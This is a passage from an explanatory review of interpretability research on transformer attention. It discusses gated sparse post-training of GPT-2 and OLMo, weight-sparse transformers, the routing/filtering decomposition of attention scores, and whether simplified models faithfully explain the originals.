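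The units can be more specific than heads. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36 + 62 =", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now includes such units in attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that make each unit attend where it does.

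Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result by splitting each of a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Attention scores then became sums over pairs of pieces. One pair detects "it" together with a verb such as "is".

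Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model of a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear when one looks at several together. The "you" unit doesn't qualify, because each of its heads performs induction on its own. The aggregate evidence for sharing is therefore good, but the specific examples are still weak.

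Even if better units replaced heads, the units' attention scores might not be simple. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional matches, each between one query feature and one key feature. They could not find a version that was reasonably accurate and used far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more barely improved it. Luger and colleagues think that many units of attention may need only two to six dimensions, a size researchers have managed to interpret in other settings. Some units may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head, and for those even a list of feature pairs could be too long to be useful.

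## Models retrained to attend to fewer tokens

If explaining one head takes a long list of feature pairs, the task may be that complicated, or the model may be using attention wastefully. Researchers can test this by penalizing connections between tokens in further training and seeing how many survive. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this with two existing language models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, hoping to make them easier to explain. Engineers use similar training to reduce computation, as in *SAS* (2026), which reports good results on reasoning and long texts.

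### A gate on every connection

Softmax weights can become tiny but never reach zero, so a penalty on the weights would still let a little information through every connection. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to each one that is either open or closed:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight. The gate $G_{ij}$ is 1 with a probability that depends on how well the query and key match, and 0 otherwise. A head copies nothing through a gate that is 0, and if all its gates are 0, it writes nothing.

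The rest of the transformer stays the same, so training can start from the original weights. It minimizes

$$\text{expected number of open gates} + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)$$

where τ is a target for the prediction loss, slightly above the original model's. The multiplier λ rises while the loss is above the target, which favours better predictions, and falls while it is below, which favours closing more gates. Another term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

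| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so their perplexity rose by roughly 2% and 4%. On a 64-token text, a head has 2,080 permitted pairs, so 0.22% is about five connections for the whole text. Together, GPT-2's 144 heads make about ten connections per token.

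Some of the lost connections probably carried very little information. An ordinary head must always attend to some token, and heads in GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first one, as an induction head does when nothing matches. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token drops to almost zero from layer 5 on. A head with gates can write nothing, so it no longer has to attend to a token that contributes little.

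The softmax still covers all visible tokens, so a token with a closed gate still affects how much attention the other tokens get. A map of the open gates therefore shows where a head's information came from, but not everything that determined how much of it the head copied.

The training texts are short, and longer ones might require more connections. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and a context of 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of connections were again enough. The model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version trained on the same texts without gates. But finding one fact takes few connections, so this is an easy test for sparse attention. Draye and colleagues did not look for circuits at this context length.

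### How much smaller the circuits are

To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues patched the activations of one head at a time, ranked the heads by the results, and added heads from the top of the list until the selected heads preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They did the same with individual connections.

One prompt contained a string of 18 letters, then the same string without its last letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to supply the missing letter, and the retrained one needed 9. In these 9 heads, each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance, as expected of induction heads on repeated text. On other tasks, including the name task, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

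The second range is less impressive than it looks because retraining had already cut the number of connections by a factor of about 450 in GPT-2 and 230 in OLMo, so each circuit now takes up a larger share of those that remain. The drop in heads is better evidence of a simpler computation, because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads.

Even that comparison may exaggerate the difference, because heads that can replace each other rank low when tested one at a time, so the list must be long before it includes enough of them. Part of the gap between 61 and 9 could therefore reflect how hard it is to find the heads the original model needs, rather than how many it needs.

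Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. For each influence of one feature on another, they measured how much of it disappeared when they left out a given head or pair of positions. Accounting for 90% of an influence took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. Analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

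One of the prompts was "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small". The graph has 82 features, most of them related to opposites, size or text in quotation marks. In the retrained model, five connections carry 80% of the influence of the "large" features on "small". All five are in late layers and run in parallel from "large" to the last token. In the original model, it takes more than 40 heads to reach the same share.

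Draye and colleagues then asked why the five heads attend to "large". Features for opposites and for size contribute most to the keys, and features for quoted text contribute most to the queries. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku using feature-pair attributions, but they also suppressed features to confirm their explanation.

### Fewer weights instead of fewer connections

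In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted models' weights instead of their attention. They trained the models from scratch on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Most of the models had eight layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 256 tokens.

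For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron or vector entry, a much smaller unit than a head. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many links as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head builds its keys from the first neuron and its values from the second, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the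 nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

A model with few weights can still have many connections between tokens. To tell whether a list is nested, one head in such a model attends to all the tokens so far and averages a signal for opening brackets over them. The penalty on open gates would push a model away from this method. The two kinds of sparsity can lead to different algorithms for the same task, which is a reason to doubt that either one simply uncovers what a dense model was doing.

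Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Removing weights from a finished model would take much less compute, but it may not simplify the model. Siyu Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then retrained it. The circuits for recognizing individual classes contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. The average circuit had 15% of all nodes in the dense model, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned models.

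### Routing and filtering

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, looked for simplicity in the attention scores of existing models. They split the score between two tokens into a mutual part and a directional part:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}+s_{ji}}{2}, \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}-s_{ji}}{2}$$

If token i gives token j a score of 3 and j gives i a score of 1, the mutual part is 2. The directional part is 1 from i to j and −1 from j to i. Jamil and Kapadia call the mutual part filtering and the directional part routing.

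They measured the effective rank of each part for 1,776 heads in five models. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns you have to add up to rebuild the table of scores. Routing in GPT-2 and Pythia had an effective rank between 2.0 and 5.2, where 2 is the lowest possible value. The heads' weights had an effective rank 2 to 7 times as high.

Low-rank routing is not evidence that a model could work with fewer connections, because low rank and few connections are different properties. A head that attends equally to all tokens uses every connection, but the rows of its attention table are all the same, so the table has rank one. If a head always attends to the previous token, it uses one connection per token, but its table has almost as many independent rows as the text has tokens.

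The ranks also come from only six texts of 10 to 49 tokens, and a low effective rank can hide small patterns that matter. When Jamil and Kapadia reduced routing in GPT-2 Large to rank 4, perplexity rose by 55%. The increase fell to 3% only at rank 32.

In a model with a causal mask, the split depends on scores the model never uses. Only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so one of the two scores for each pair has no effect. If the used score is 3 and the unused one is 1, routing is 1 and filtering is 2. If the unused score is −3, routing is 3 and filtering is 0, yet the head behaves the same. Both scores come from the same weights, so the unused ones aren't arbitrary, but nothing in training rewards making them meaningful.

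Jamil and Kapadia also trained new models with a design they call S-D attention. In these models, scores between different tokens can only be directional, and filtering is reduced to one number per token and head, which affects only the token's score for itself. The design made predictions worse. At 125 million parameters, it raised perplexity from 27.9 to 31.1, or to 37.4 without layer normalization. They then removed or simplified each part in GPT-2 Large and in the S-D model without layer normalization. The perplexities come from different text collections, so only changes within a column are comparable.

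| Change to the scores | GPT-2 Large | S-D model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 35.0 |
| Routing removed | 985 | 699 |
| Filtering removed | 12,034 | 81 |
| Routing reduced to rank 4 | +55% | +64% |
| Filtering reduced to rank 4 | +3,445% | +0.9% |

Filtering matters more in GPT-2 Large, and routing matters more in the S-D model. The S-D model's design gives filtering no role between different tokens, so only routing can act there. Jamil and Kapadia nevertheless argue that the design merely permits the reversal, and that ordinary attention obscures a structure that models would otherwise learn in training.

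The new model was also a poor guide to ordinary attention. When Jamil and Kapadia simplified its first seven layers together, perplexity rose by less than 5%. Simplifying just the first three layers of an ordinary model of the same size raised it by 41%.

### Does the retrained model explain the original?

Draye and colleagues think their result suggests that much of the computation in attention is redundant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Draye co-wrote, similarly suggests that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise". But the original model may have used the connections that retraining removed, and retraining may have taught it a method that needs fewer.

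Suppose a model has to continue "These two dogs" with "are". All three words indicate a plural. The original model might combine evidence from all of them, while the retrained model attends only to "dogs". The words almost always agree in ordinary text, so both methods give the same predictions and the same loss. The difference would show only in unusual text, such as "These two dog". So neither constraining the loss nor training the new model to imitate the original's predictions can ensure that the method stays the same.

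According to Draye and colleagues, forcing each token to keep only its k strongest connections breaks a finished model. This is evidence against the idea that the lost connections were only noise, but it is not conclusive. The rule keeps the same number of connections for every token, so it may cut some that the gates would have left open. The weak connections could also add up to a nearly constant vector that later layers depend on but that carries no information about the text.

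Draye and colleagues also compared the original GPT-2 with the retrained version. On the name task and a task with years, the two versions shared 40 to 50% of their most important heads. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many heads they compared, because two random sets of 9 heads out of 144 would share about 6% on average, while two random sets of 61 would share 42%. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Retraining therefore did more than remove unimportant connections from the original model. Draye and colleagues conclude that it reorganized the computation, and they stress that they did not aim to preserve the original circuits.

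Overlap is a crude measure, since a head's function can change during retraining or move to a different head. A better test would keep the original model's weights and block the connections that the retrained model closes on the same text, replacing what each connection carries with its average. If the original still predicts well, it didn't need the details that those connections carried. If it predicts badly, retraining must have changed the method. Researchers could also make the same change inside both models, such as swapping the information about which name occurred twice, and check whether their answers change in the same way.

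Both tests need a third model for comparison, with the same further training but no gates. Zhang included such a control for the image classifiers and found that retraining alone made the circuits slightly larger and changed several other measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did. Draye and colleagues compared their circuits only with those of the original GPT-2 and OLMo.

Gao and colleagues came closer to a causal comparison. They trained a sparse four-layer model alongside a dense one that was already trained, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' vectors at every layer. Training also had to preserve the dense model's predictions when one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, translated the change and applied it to the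 dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

These experiments show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that affects its answer, but not that it finds and copies the mark by the same steps as the sparse model.

Better evidence comes from an error that Gao and colleagues predicted. The sparse model detects nesting from the average number of opening brackets per token. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than one bracket among 10. The model should therefore classify a long nested list as flat, and it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same error, which suggests that they also average over the text, although other methods could fail on long lists too.

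A neat circuit can be wrong even about the sparse model it comes from. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in dense models on most tasks. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

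In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had different genders. When both names had the same gender, the model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. These circuits apparently picked the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training. Drori also set the unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

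In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the original model's weights instead of training a new model. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, chosen to give nearly the same outputs on real text. Replacing one matrix this way usually produced circuits with fewer links than other methods found, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once, the errors built up, and they had to retrain the remaining nonzero entries. The method stays much closer to the original computation than retraining with gates does. But every token still attends to all the earlier ones, so the method doesn't show which of those connections GPT-2 needs.
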